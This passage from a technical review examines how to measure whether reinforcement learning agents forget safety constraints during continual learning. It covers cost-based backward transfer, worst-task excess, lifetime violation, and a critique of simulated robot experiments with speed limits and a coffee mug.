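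A log of interventions can still be misleading if the environment changes. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) define the intervention rate as the share of steps on which the policy proposes an action that the shield does not allow. They trained policies to drive a simulated vehicle around ten obstacles, then changed its mass, braking force and acceleration. With weaker brakes, an updated shield intervened more often because the vehicle needed more room to stop, although the policy's weights had not changed. With a lighter vehicle or stronger acceleration, the intervention rate also rose, but the vehicle reached its goals at least as often as before. A shield that still assumed the old brakes or mass let collisions through, and its log would not show the actions it had wrongly allowed.

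Other recent work on shields in changing environments mostly reports what happened despite the shield. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures peak risk and violations just after the environment switches. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield for simulated driving that becomes stricter as traffic gets denser or the remaining safety budget shrinks. The shield cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The paper includes the frequency of interventions in a formula that limits how much reward can be lost to the shield, but does not report it among the measured results. Because the same policy also drove without the shield, the higher collision rate directly measures how often the policy crashes when nothing corrects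 it. This comparison is easy to run in a simulator but would be dangerous on a road.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) plots how often, over time, a shield found no action that met its risk limit and had to fall back on the safest ones available. The shield updated its estimate of the environment every 1,000 episodes, while the environment itself stayed the same. The plotted rate depends on how much the shield had learned and where the agent went, and it does not measure how often the agent proposed an action the shield had to block.

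A log that could reveal forgetting would record each proposed action, its probability, and the version of the shield that checked it. When the shield changes, researchers could run the old proposals through the new version to tell whether a rise in blocked attempts came from a stricter shield or a worse policy.

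## Measures built on cost: backward transfer and lifetime violation

Counts of catastrophes and blocked attempts come from the agent's current task, so they stop being informative when that task has no hazard. Researchers in continual learning had a similar problem with accuracy, because a model's score on its current task doesn't show what it has forgotten about earlier ones. They solve it by keeping a test for every task and repeating all the tests after each phase of training. If the tests record cost instead of accuracy, they can detect a forgotten constraint before the hazard returns.

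### The matrix of tasks and training phases

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out the procedure for image classifiers. They trained a network on 20 tasks in a row. In one experiment, each task was to recognise handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After every task they tested the network on all 20 and recorded the accuracies in a matrix *R*, where *R*(*t*,*i*) is the accuracy on task *i* after training phase *t*. Each column therefore shows how accuracy on one task changed during training. The diagonal entry *R*(*i*,*i*) is the accuracy on task *i* just after the network had learned it.

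Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal. For *T* tasks,

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R(T,i)-R(i,i)\big)$$

The sum leaves out the last task because no training follows it. A negative value means later training made the network worse at earlier tasks. On the rotated digits, an unprotected network that saw each task's data once had a backward transfer of −0.08. With five passes over each task's data, it was −0.40, an average loss of 40 percentage points on the earlier tasks.

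Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting against the best score the model ever had on a task:

$$f_i^{\,t}=\max_{l<t}R(l,i)-R(t,i)$$

In their example, a model's accuracy on its first task goes 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 as it learns four tasks. The loss measured by backward transfer is 0.2, the difference between the first and last scores. Their formula gives 0.3 because it also counts the loss of the 0.1 gained from learning the second task. They add that other measures of correctness can replace accuracy without changing the definitions.

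Reinforcement learning researchers use much the same formulas. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual method as comparing a task's score at the end of its own training with its score at the end of the whole sequence. *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark based on the video game *Doom*, averages several tests at each point to smooth out fluctuations. It also has to convert kill counts, survival times and other scores to a common scale, with a random agent near 0 and a fully trained one near 1. Costs already have a natural scale, set by the cost limit.

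### Putting cost in place of accuracy

Let *C*(*t*,*i*) be the average cost per episode on task *i* after training phase *t*. Cost-based backward transfer is then

$$\text{BWT}_C=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(C(T,i)-C(i,i)\big)$$

This formula adapts Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's and is not an established measure. Because it uses cost instead of accuracy, its sign has the opposite meaning, so a positive value means that safety on earlier tasks got worse.

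Under the definition of safe continual reinforcement learning that Coursey and colleagues use, every entry in column *i* of this matrix, from row *i* downward, must stay at or below that task's limit *d*ᵢ. Their results do not fill in the matrix, though, because they report total cost and measure forgetting on reward. Their earlier study (Coursey et al., 2025) came close. When choosing how strongly to protect a network's old weights, they tested the agent at every epoch on both an intact robot and a damaged one. They compared the results by reward, but the same test episodes could have supplied the costs.

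Suppose an agent learns tasks A, B and C in turn, and each has a cost limit of 25. The numbers below are invented.

| | Cost on A | Cost on B | Cost on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 20 | | |
| After training on B | 35 | 22 | |
| After training on C | 60 | 23 | 18 |

The cost on A has risen by 40 since its own training, and the cost on B by 1, so

$$\text{BWT}_C=\frac{(60-20)+(23-22)}{2}=20.5$$

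The training log contains only the diagonal entries, which are 20, 22 and 18 at the ends of the three phases. All three are below the limit, and the last is the lowest. Someone reading the log would conclude that the agent was becoming safer, even though its cost on A had reached more than twice the limit.

The second row shows that the cost on A was already 35 after training on B, so a test at that point would have revealed the violation one phase earlier. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's backward transfer uses only the final row. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on malware classification, instead averages over every pair of an earlier task and a later phase, which gives (15 + 40 + 1)/3, or about 18.7, in the example. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) also examines the pairs separately to find which tasks interfere with each other. In the example, this breakdown shows that training on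 B caused part of the damage to A and training on C caused the rest, while C barely affected B.

### Choosing the baseline

Chaudhry and colleagues' formula is harder to adapt to cost. The best past score becomes the lowest past cost, and the formula includes phases before the model trained on the task. Including them matters little for accuracy, because an untrained classifier usually does badly. But under a speed limit, a robot that hasn't yet learned to run has a cost of 0. If it then learns to run at a cost of 20, well within the limit, the formula would count the increase as 20 points of forgotten safety. The comparison should therefore start from the phase in which the agent trained on the task, though even then a low cost may come from a period when the agent was performing badly.

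The diagonal is not always the right baseline either, because an agent may have learned a constraint before the sequence began. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which trains a general-purpose robot policy on a series of new tasks, adds a row 0 for the original policy, so it can measure the change on tasks that never appear in the series. For cost, the difference *C*(*t*,*i*) − *C*(0,*i*) would show whether training had weakened a constraint that was not part of the training.

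Testers must also decide whether to tell the agent which task it faces. Chaudhry and colleagues distinguish tests that give a classifier each image's task label from harder tests that do not. A digit classifier might have to choose between two digits with the label, but among all ten without it. A returning hazard may come without a label, so a matrix filled in using task labels could make the agent look safer than it will be. *Dream to Remember* describes modules that serve a single task and never change after its training, and so have zero forgetting by construction. An agent with a separate safe module for each task would also have zero cost-based backward transfer, but it could still cause harm by using the wrong module.

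### How an average hides a violation

Suppose that task A's cost rises from 20 to 40 during later training, while task B's falls from 24 to 4. The average change is

$$\frac{(40-20)+(4-24)}{2}=0$$

Backward transfer is zero even though task A is 15 over its limit. An improvement on one task can't compensate for a violation on another, because the people near task A gain nothing from the agent's extra care on task B.

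The repair is to count only cost above the limit, separately for each task, and report the worst one:

$$E(t,i)=\max\big(0,\;C(t,i)-d_i\big)\qquad W(t)=\max_{i\le t}\frac{E(t,i)}{d_i}$$

*E* is the excess on one task. *W* is the largest value, across tasks, of the excess divided by that task's limit, which allows comparison between tasks with different limits. Here the excess is 15 on A and 0 on B, so *W* is 0.6. In the first example, *W* is 0 after training on A, 0.4 after B and 1.4 after C. If a task has several kinds of cost, each needs its own entry, for the same reason that each task does.

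The excess should still appear next to the change, because neither is enough on its own to identify forgetting. The table gives four cases with a limit of 25.

| Cost after the task's own training | Cost after the last phase | Change | Excess | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | +20 | 15 | The agent met the limit and no longer does |
| 5 | 20 | +15 | 0 | The agent has become less careful but still meets the limit |
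| 40 | 40 | 0 | 15 | The agent never learned the constraint |
| 24 | 4 | −20 | 0 | The agent has become safer, or worse at the task |

The second case is a reason to keep the original costs as well. The excess stays at zero while the cost climbs from 5 to 24, so only the original costs could have given a warning before the agent crossed the limit.

Testers need a matching matrix of rewards or success rates to settle the last case, because incompetence also keeps cost low. They also need the reward on the current task, because an agent that has learned nothing new will usually have kept its constraints. Chaudhry and colleagues call the inability to learn new tasks intransigence and report it alongside forgetting.

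Some cost limits are also too loose to reveal forgetting. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, each with a limit of 25. Even an algorithm that ignored cost finished within the limit on the easiest versions of two tasks, one where a humanoid must stay below a set height and one where a walker must avoid hazards in its path. An agent could completely forget the constraint on such a task and still not exceed the limit. Testers can check for this by training one agent without the constraint. If that agent also meets the limit, the task's column of the matrix can't show whether the constrained agent has forgotten anything.

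### Noise in the worst-task figure

Reporting the worst task tends to overstate the excess cost, because each entry in the matrix is estimated from a limited number of episodes and taking the maximum favours estimates that are high by chance. Suppose the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 50, the tester runs ten episodes per task, and the agent's true cost on each task is exactly at the limit of 25. The standard error of each entry is 50/√10, or about 16. If the errors are roughly normal, the expected excess on one task is about 6, although the true excess is zero. With ten such tasks, the expected excess on the worst one is about 24, so the agent would appear to have incurred nearly twice the cost allowed.

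Averaging over more episodes reduces the problem. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues averaged the cost of each final policy over 128 episodes. In the example, that many episodes would reduce the standard error to 4.4 and the expected worst excess to about 7. A tester could also rerun the worst task on fresh episodes before raising an alarm, since an entry that was high only by luck will usually be lower the second time.

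To compare training methods, researchers also need several complete training runs. In *CRAX*, the 95% confidence interval around a method's average final score was about ±90% of the average with two runs and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower interval than twenty because the first three happened to agree. The number of runs matters less to someone monitoring one agent, because they want to know whether that agent has forgotten, not how often its training method causes forgetting.

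Even 128 ordinary episodes of an old task will usually miss a hazard that appears in one episode in a thousand, and the matrix entry will then look fine.

### Lifetime cumulative violation

The matrix describes what an agent would do at particular moments. Lifetime cumulative violation adds up what it has done, counting all cost above the limit over the agent's training and use. The formula in *CRAX* covers a single training run, from step *T*₀ to step *T*₁:

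$$\text{CumViol}(\pi)=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C^{\pi}(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt$$

*Ĉ*(*t*) is the average cost per episode measured after *t* steps, and *d* is the limit. The integral adds up the excess, and the division expresses it as an average fraction of the limit. A value of 0.5 means that the excess averaged half the limit over the run, counting safe periods as zero.

The benchmark shows that algorithms can look equally safe by their final costs even if some violated the constraint during training. The researchers tracked four constrained algorithms on a task in which a humanoid must stay below a speed limit. All four finished within the limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training, and the average overshoot of one was larger than the limit itself.

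To extend the measure to an agent's whole life, the period has to run from the start of training through every task and every return of an old one. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues did not use the formula this way. In episodes instead of steps, the total before normalisation is

$$V=\sum_{n}\max\big(0,\;\bar C_n-d_n\big)$$

where *C̄*ₙ is the agent's average cost around episode *n* and *d*ₙ is the limit of the task it is doing then. The average should come before the subtraction. An agent whose episodes alternate between costs of 0 and 50 has an average of 25 and meets the limit, but an episode-by-episode subtraction would count 12.5 of excess per episode.

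In the first example, suppose the agent stayed within the limit during all three training phases. *V* is then zero after task C, although the cost matrix shows that the agent would incur 60 on task A. Now task A returns. The cost starts at 60 and falls in a straight line to 25 over 200 episodes as the agent relearns the constraint. The excess starts at 35 and ends at 0, so the total is the area of a triangle:

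$$V=\tfrac12\times 35\times 200=3{,}500$$

The lifetime violation sum did not change until the agent was already violating the limit. It is an accurate record of harm, which researchers need to compare agents after the fact, but they could not have used it to predict the violation.

Normalising over a lifetime can also make an agent's safety record look better than it was. If each of the three phases lasted 1,000 episodes, the agent has trained for 3,200 episodes by the time it recovers, and its normalised violation is 3,500/(25 × 3,200), or about 0.044. With phases of 10,000 episodes it is 0.0046. The agent incurs the same violation on its return to A in both cases, but the second denominator includes ten times as much uneventful training. Over the 200 episodes of the recurrence alone, the normalised violation is 0.7. A report on forgetting should therefore give the unnormalised total, or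 normalise over the period after the hazard returns.

The formula also divides by the limit, so it fails when the limit is zero, as it is for catastrophes in the Q-learning experiments. The unnormalised total still works in that case. If the agent exceeded the limit while first learning a task, *V* mixes that early cost with the cost caused by forgetting, unless the researchers keep separate totals for first encounters and returns.

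### Length, peak and recovery

With a cost limit of 25, a total violation of 3,500 can describe very different events. One agent's cost starts at 60 and falls in a straight line to the limit over 200 episodes. Another's starts at 375 and falls in a straight line to the limit over 20 episodes. A third's stays at 26 for 3,500 episodes. An engineer would worry most about the second agent if severe episodes destroy equipment, and perhaps about the third if small violations cause gradual wear.

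The peak cost at recurrence separates these cases, at 60 for the first agent, 375 for the second and 26 for the third. In the example, the matrix also predicted this peak, since the last test on task A had already given 60. In practice, whether a test predicts the peak depends on how closely the test environment resembles the one in which the hazard returns.

How informative a peak is depends on how the cost is defined. If the cost is 1 for every step above a speed limit, a robot slightly over the limit and one at twice the limit get the same cost. *CRAX* also offers a cost that grows with the distance above the threshold, which would distinguish the two.

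Recovery time, the time an agent takes to get back under the cost limit, can be adapted from a measure of performance. Tomashevskiy defines adjustment time as the time an agent needs, after its environment changes, to bring its performance acceptably close to the best possible. He adds that the agent must satisfy its safety constraints during this period, and gives the example of a car that crashes because its control system adjusts too slowly. For cost, the corresponding measure is the number of episodes between the hazard's return and the point from which the average cost stays below the limit. The average has to stay there because a noisy average can dip below the limit for a few episodes by luck. In the task A example, the recovery time is 200 episodes. If the agent originally needed 2,000 episodes to learn that task's constraint, that would suggest that it retained some of what it had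 learned.

All of these figures treat an episode's cost as one number, which hides how the unsafe steps were arranged within it. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths of a simulated agent through a forbidden zone. The total costs are similar, but one path has eight unsafe steps in a row and the other has at most three. They argue that staying in the zone for a long time is more harmful than occasionally crossing its edge, and propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC):

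$$\text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_{\tau}^{\max}}{l_{\tau}}\Big]$$

*D* is a batch of trajectories, *d*^max is the longest run of unsafe steps in trajectory τ, and *l* is the trajectory's length. The measure divides each trajectory's longest unsafe run by its length, takes the largest result in each batch, and averages these over batches. Eckel and colleagues calculate the measure separately for each third of training, so that later behaviour doesn't affect the figure for an earlier period. They also average only the worst tenth of batches, to focus on the riskiest behaviour.

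Their results show that an algorithm can finish with a lower cost than another and still score worse on the worst-tenth measure during training. In one version of their test environment, with a cost limit of 5, the algorithm SAC-Lag finished with an average cost of 3.32 and TRPO-Lag with 9.39. But in the middle third of training, the worst-tenth measure was 0.63 for SAC-Lag and 0.22 for TRPO-Lag. In a full episode of 50 steps, 0.63 corresponds to about 31 unsafe steps in a row. To apply the measure to forgetting, researchers would calculate it over a period that starts when the old hazard returns.

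EMCC suits harms that build up with exposure, such as overheating or speeding. It is a poor measure of collisions, where a single unsafe step can be the whole accident. It also depends on episode length, so a run of eight steps gives 0.16 in a 50-step episode and 0.008 in a 1,000-step one. A raw count of steps is easier to compare across tasks of different lengths.

Eckel and colleagues also report the conditional value at risk, the average cost over a chosen share of the worst episodes, which reveals rare disasters that an ordinary average hides. If 95 of 100 episodes have a cost of 10 and the other five have a cost of 300, the ordinary average is 24.5, just under a limit of 25, but the conditional value at risk for the worst 5% is 300. Adding this measure to each entry of the cost matrix would help when an old hazard appears in only some episodes, but at least a few test episodes would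 still have to contain the hazard.

### What each measure needs and when it moves

The next table applies when researchers fill in the cost matrix by testing the agent on old tasks and calculate the other measures from the agent's ordinary record.

| Measure | Needs access to old tasks | Needs a known limit | When it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based backward transfer | Yes | No | Leading: at the first test after the cost on an old task changes |
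| Excess per task, and worst task | Yes | Yes | Leading: at the first test after the cost crosses the limit |
| Lifetime cumulative violation | No | Yes | Lagging: once the agent exceeds the limit |
| Longest run of unsafe steps | No | No | Lagging: once unsafe steps occur |
| Peak cost at recurrence | No | No | Lagging: when the hazard returns |
| Time to get back under the limit | No | Yes | Lagging: known only after the agent has recovered |

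Peak cost and recovery time also require researchers to know when the hazard came back. Coursey and colleagues assume in their experiments that the agent is told whenever the task changes. In operation, an old hazard could return unnoticed, and researchers would start measuring recovery time too late.

Whether a measure can warn of a hazard before it returns depends on where the data come from as well as on the formula. A tester could run an old task in a simulator, let a copy of the agent relearn it, and measure the peak, the longest unsafe run and the recovery time. These would then be leading measures for the real system. On a physical robot, the same test could cause the harm it is meant to predict, and the old task may no longer exist.

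Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's training method suggests a check that needs only stored data. They keep some examples from each old task and, before every update, calculate the direction of weight change that would reduce the error on those examples. If the proposed update points against that direction for any old task, it will probably increase the error there. They check each task separately, so an improvement on one doesn't cancel out a loss on another. They use the result to correct the update, but a researcher could record it instead.

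For cost, the corresponding quantity is

$$\Delta C_i\approx \nabla_{\theta}C_i\cdot\Delta\theta$$

where Δθ is the proposed change in the weights and the gradient describes how task *i*'s expected cost responds to each weight. A positive value predicts that the update will make the agent less safe on task *i*, before anyone applies it. The approximation holds only for small updates, and small errors can accumulate over millions of them. The gradient also has to come from stored experience, which may contain few examples of the hazard if the agent had already learned to avoid it.

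## Damaged robots and a coffee mug: returning to old tasks as the test

Researchers can test whether an agent has kept an old constraint by returning the agent to the old task. Coursey and colleagues did this with simulated robots in a 2025 study and a larger one in 2026. The studies show that cost often rises when the task changes, but their measures cannot establish that forgetting is the cause.

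### The robots and their tasks

In 2025, Coursey and colleagues began with two standard simulated robots, a two-legged "cheetah" that moves in a vertical plane and a four-legged "ant". Each earns reward for moving forward quickly, minus a small deduction for large actions, and incurs a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit. The limit is about 3.2 metres per second for the cheetah and 2.6 for the ant.

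Every million steps, the robot loses legs or gets them back. The cheetah loses its front or back leg, and the ant loses both front or both back legs. The order is intact, no back, intact, no front, no back, intact, no front, intact, for a total of eight million steps. The researchers chose such severe damage because with milder changes, such as to mass or friction, an agent could learn one policy that worked in every condition and would not need continual learning.

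The 2026 study added a robot arm. It learns to turn off a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then goes through the three tasks again, with two million steps for each visit to a task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, in a random position that the agent can observe. The cost on each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying on its side adds 90 per step. An episode lasts 500 steps, even if the mug falls over.

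### The algorithms and their results

Coursey and colleagues compared eight algorithms in 2026:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) maximises reward, limits how far each update can move the policy, and ignores cost.
- CPO is constrained policy optimisation, which looks for updates that raise reward while keeping the estimated cost under the limit.
- PPO-Lag adds a cost penalty to PPO and adjusts its weight, raising it while cost is above the limit and lowering it while cost is below.
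- CPPO-PID uses the same kind of penalty, but its weight also responds to how long cost has been too high and how fast it is rising.
- PPO+EWC adds elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to the network weights that mattered most on earlier tasks. It ignores cost.
- Safe EWC is PPO+EWC with five times the cost subtracted from the reward.
- CF-EWC is PPO+EWC with less protection for weights that mattered on steps with a cost.
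- Experience replay trains PPO on an equal mix of new steps and steps from a store of the last five million.

The table shows selected 2026 results for the cheetah and the ant, with standard deviations over five runs and all tasks. The paper gives no standard deviations for normalised forgetting.

| Robot | Algorithm | Final reward | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | PPO | 2,078.8 ± 559.2 | 0.242 | 7,368.4 ± 2,759.2 |
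| Cheetah | CPO | 1,536.3 ± 120.1 | 0.588 | 495.5 ± 109.6 |
| Cheetah | CPPO-PID | 1,487.8 ± 330.2 | 0.242 | 576.5 ± 280.5 |
| Cheetah | PPO+EWC | 2,036.6 ± 555.9 | 0.242 | 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4 |
| Cheetah | Safe EWC | 1,631.3 ± 240.6 | 0.180 | 393.1 ± 452.4 |
| Cheetah | Experience replay | 504.9 ± 294.7 | 0.173 | 666.7 ± 1,181.9 |
| Ant | CPO | 2,708.7 ± 117.7 | 0.303 | 886.4 ± 85.7 |
| Ant | PPO+EWC | 3,645.3 ± 332.4 | 0.008 | 11,061.7 ± 2,273.2 |
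| Ant | Safe EWC | 2,689.9 ± 71.9 | 0.051 | 312.4 ± 65.5 |

PPO and PPO+EWC, which ignore cost, had far higher total costs than CPO, CPPO-PID and Safe EWC. Experience replay also ignores cost, but its total on the cheetah was close to CPPO-PID's. Among the algorithms that account for cost, CPO forgot the most and Safe EWC had the lowest total cost on both robots. Coursey and colleagues conclude that Safe EWC is the best compromise on these robots but that no existing method solves the problem.

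The evidence for Safe EWC is much stronger on the ant than on the cheetah. On the ant, its total cost is about a third of CPO's, and the gap is several times the standard deviations. On the cheetah, the gap is about 100, well within Safe EWC's standard deviation of 452. For the cheetah without its front leg, the ranking reversed between the studies. In 2025, Coursey and colleagues reported a total cost of 17.4 for Safe EWC and 629.7 for CPO, but in 2026 the figures were 358.7 and 39.0. The later study retuned the algorithms' settings, which may explain the change, but the reversal makes these results weak evidence of which method retains the limit.

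### Forgetting measured on reward

Both studies measure forgetting on reward. When an agent returns to a task, the researchers compare its reward at the end of the previous visit with its reward just after the return:

$$\text{forgetting}=r_{\text{final}}-r_{\text{immediate}}$$

To get the normalised forgetting in the table, the 2026 study averages each reward over 20 episodes, then divides the result by how much the agent's reward changed during learning. For the robot arm, it uses success rate instead of reward.

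In the speed tasks, the forgetting score can improve when a robot forgets the speed limit, because the robot runs faster and earns more reward. Suppose an intact cheetah averages 3.0 metres per second at the end of a visit. Over a 1,000-step episode, it earns about 3,000, ignoring the deduction for large actions. It then forgets the limit, but not how to run, and averages 3.9 when it next has both legs. It now earns about 3,900, so its forgetting score is −900, which counts as an improvement. An agent that forgets how to run gets a high forgetting score even though it stays under the limit.

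Agents that had little to forget also score well on this measure. Experience replay has the lowest normalised forgetting on the cheetah but also by far the lowest reward, and Coursey and colleagues attribute its low cost to slow learning as well. On the ant, most algorithms approached their best performance only near the end of the sequence, so agents were often still improving when they returned to a task, which kept forgetting low.

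Total cost has a different problem. For each task, the researchers add up the cost over all visits and divide by the number of visits:

$$\text{total cost}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \text{cost}_i$$

An agent with a cost of 600 on its first visit to a task and 100 on its second has learned the constraint, while an agent with 100 and then 600 has probably forgotten it. Both have an average cost of 350, but reporting the visits separately would distinguish them.

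Readers also can't check the totals against the cost limit, which the researchers set at 25 for the algorithms that use one. The totals presumably add up episode averages that the software logged at intervals, rather than counting every step above the speed limit. PPO's total on the intact cheetah was about 20,000 per visit. As a count of steps, that would be only 2% of a million, but PPO's final reward of about 3,900 implies an average speed well above the speed limit. The totals can rank algorithms, but they don't show whether an agent met its cost limit at the end of a visit.

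### The spikes at the button task

To look for forgetting of the safety constraint itself, Coursey and colleagues plotted the robot arm's cost around task changes. CPO's cost spiked when the arm first moved from the faucet to the button, and again when it returned to the button after four million steps on the drawer and the faucet. Safe EWC showed no such spikes. They conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets to respect its safety constraints when the reward changes.

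The spike on the first visit is weak evidence of forgetting. The agent had never pushed the button before, so it could not have forgotten how to do so without touching the mug. It had learned to avoid the mug while reaching for a faucet, which requires a different movement. The spike may show that the constraint did not generalise to unfamiliar movements, or it may come from ordinary trial and error as the agent searched for the new reward.

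The spike on the second visit is better evidence because the agent had already trained on the same task for two million steps. If its cost was low at the end of the first visit and high in the first episodes of the second, then training on the other tasks caused the increase. The agent may have lost its caution around the mug, or it may have lost some of its skill with the arm and knocked the mug over by accident. CPO's success rate on the button task was on average 24 percentage points lower when it returned to the task than when it had left, although the standard deviation was 38 points.

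The button is also an odd task for testing the constraint. The average total cost there was 8,388 for CPO and 4,296 for plain PPO, which was not trained to avoid the mug but succeeded at the task every time. The standard deviations are larger than the averages, so the difference may be noise. Still, an arm that pushes the button well seems to avoid the mug easily, whether or not it has learned a constraint. CPO's costs on the faucet and the drawer were more than ten times higher than on the button.

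### A control that would separate the explanations

The researchers could find out what caused the spikes by saving a copy of the agent whenever the task changes and testing the copies with learning off. For the first visit to the button, they would need to run three tests:

1. Test the copy from the end of faucet training on the faucet task, to confirm that its cost is low.
2. Test the same copy on the button task, before any training there.
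3. Train the agent on the button for a while, then test a new copy on the faucet task.

If the cost in test 1 is low, the other two results narrow down the cause.

| Cost of the old copy on the button | Cost of the new copy on the faucet | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The constraint did not carry over to the new movement, and the agent has forgotten nothing |
| Low | High | Training on the button made the agent forget the constraint |
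| High | High | The constraint did not carry over, and the agent then forgot it on the old task too |
| Low | Low | Any spike came from trial and error on the new task |

For the second visit, the researchers would test two copies of the agent on the button task, one from the end of the first visit and one from the end of the faucet training just before the return. Because the task is the same, a higher cost for the later copy would mean that the agent had forgotten something. A lower success rate for that copy would suggest that lost skill was part of the problem.

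Anisimov and colleagues ran the most important of these tests in their grid worlds, returning agents to an old map after training them on a new one. Their results for EWC show why individual runs matter. After training with EWC, agents scored perfectly on the new Frozen Lake map and still chose safely in 94% of critical states on the old one. But only 60% of their trajectories on the old map were safe, with a standard deviation of 0.49 over ten runs. Anisimov and colleagues do not list the runs, but six completely safe runs and four completely unsafe ones would give these figures, and in that case the average would describe none of the ten agents.

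CPO's spike appeared only once the arm was hitting the mug, but testing the copy in a simulator could reveal the same problem beforehand.

### Low cost through failure

The robot arm's results show that an incompetent agent can easily look safe. The table gives the averages over all three tasks.

| Algorithm | Success rate | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
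| CPO | 0.85 ± 0.24 | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.12 ± 0.22 | 0.025 | 55,758 ± 97,359 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.01 ± 0.02 | −0.618 | 18,057 ± 20,716 |
| PPO+EWC | 0.88 ± 0.17 | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
| Safe EWC | 0.14 ± 0.24 | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |

CPPO-PID has the lowest cost and the lowest forgetting, but it succeeded only 1% of the time. Its success rate on each task changed by at most about one percentage point between visits, and its forgetting score of −0.618 suggests a large improvement only because a tiny change was divided by a tiny range. Safe EWC has the next lowest cost and a success rate of 14%. Coursey and colleagues acknowledge that it probably puts safety ahead of performance, yet they still count it as the best compromise between success, forgetting and safety. When an arm rarely reaches its goal, low cost and low forgetting don't show that it remembers how to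 get there without tipping the mug.

Agents seem to have been most dangerous when they had only partly learned to reach a goal. Safe EWC succeeded on the button task 39% of the time, with a total cost of 42,172. On the faucet and the drawer, where it almost never succeeded, its cost was between 16,000 and 17,000. PPO-Lag followed the same pattern, with a cost of 121,709 on the button, where it succeeded 28% of the time, and costs of 30,671 and 14,895 on the other tasks, where it succeeded 4% of the time. PPO succeeded on the button every time and had a very low cost. Cost may therefore rise as an incompetent agent improves and fall again once it becomes skilled, even if it learns nothing about the constraint.

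The cost limit may have contributed to the low success rates. Coursey and colleagues kept the limit at 25 because they considered a tilt of 25 degrees acceptable. But if the limit applies to the whole episode, as in the speed tasks, a single step at a tilt of 25 degrees reaches it. Over a full episode of 500 steps, the mug could lean by only 0.05 degrees on average. An agent under such a strict limit might do best by staying away from the mug, and so from the goal behind it. Safe EWC does not use the limit, but it subtracts 450 points of reward for every step the mug lies on its side, which could have the same effect.

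One way to expose incompetence is to report the share of episodes in which the agent both completes the task and stays within the cost limit. This safe success rate can't be higher than the success rate, so it is at most 1% for CPPO-PID and 14% for Safe EWC. It could be as high as 85% for CPO, but the published averages aren't enough to calculate it. Researchers should still report success and cost separately, because a drop in safe success could come from a loss of either skill or caution.

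### A hazard that never leaves

The sequences also can't test for latent forgetting, because the hazard is present in every task. The speed limit applies whether or not the robot has all its legs, and the mug stands on the table whether the arm is reaching for the faucet, the button or the drawer. The agents receive a cost whenever they violate the constraint, so the algorithms that use cost can correct forgetting as it appears. These experiments therefore show what happens to a constraint when the agent's body or task changes, but not when the agent has no reason to practise it.

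The cheetah experiment unintentionally comes close to testing a hazard that goes away and returns. With a leg missing, the cheetah can hardly run fast enough to break the speed limit, so the hazard is rare in those phases. PPO, which ignored the limit, had a total cost of about 20,007 per visit on the intact cheetah, 1,196 without the back leg and 903 without the front leg. The intact cheetah returns after gaps of one million, two million and one million steps.

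If the agent forgets more during longer gaps, its cost should be higher just after the two-million-step gap than after the others. The training curves contain the data for this comparison, but neither study makes it. Coursey and colleagues (2025) noticed that Safe EWC broke the limit more than CPO early on and less by the fourth visit to the intact robot. They suggest that Safe EWC may help the agent remember the constraint between visits, but the change could also mean that the agent had had more practice.

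Such a comparison would be rough anyway, because the robot regains its leg just as the hazard returns, and a spike in cost could come from the sudden change in its body. The ant is even less useful, because it can still break the limit often without two of its legs. PPO's total cost was 7,807 without the front legs and 5,376 without the back legs, compared with 14,360 for the intact ant.

### An experiment with hazard-free gaps

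A cleaner experiment would remove the hazard and leave everything else alone. With the robot arm, it could have three phases:

1. Train the agent on the faucet task with the mug on the table until it succeeds reliably and stays within its cost limit.
2. Take the mug away and continue training on the same task for a gap of *g* steps.
3. Put the mug back and measure the cost, first with learning off and then with learning on.

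The researchers would repeat this for gaps of, say, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 million steps. A single run of 10 million steps without the mug could supply a saved copy at each of these lengths, and they would bring the mug back for each copy separately.

The copy with a gap of zero is the baseline, since it has had no chance to forget. With learning off, any increase in cost for later copies is due to training during the gap, because the arm, the task and the mug are the same. If the cost rises steadily with *g*, the agent is gradually losing the constraint. If it jumps after 100,000 steps and then stays level, most of the forgetting happens early, and testing the agent once every million steps would detect it too late.

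Two further agents would help to interpret the results. One would train with the mug on the table throughout, to show whether long training alone weakens the constraint. The other would never see the mug during training. If this agent rarely knocks over the mug, as PPO rarely did on the button task, the researchers need a harder task.

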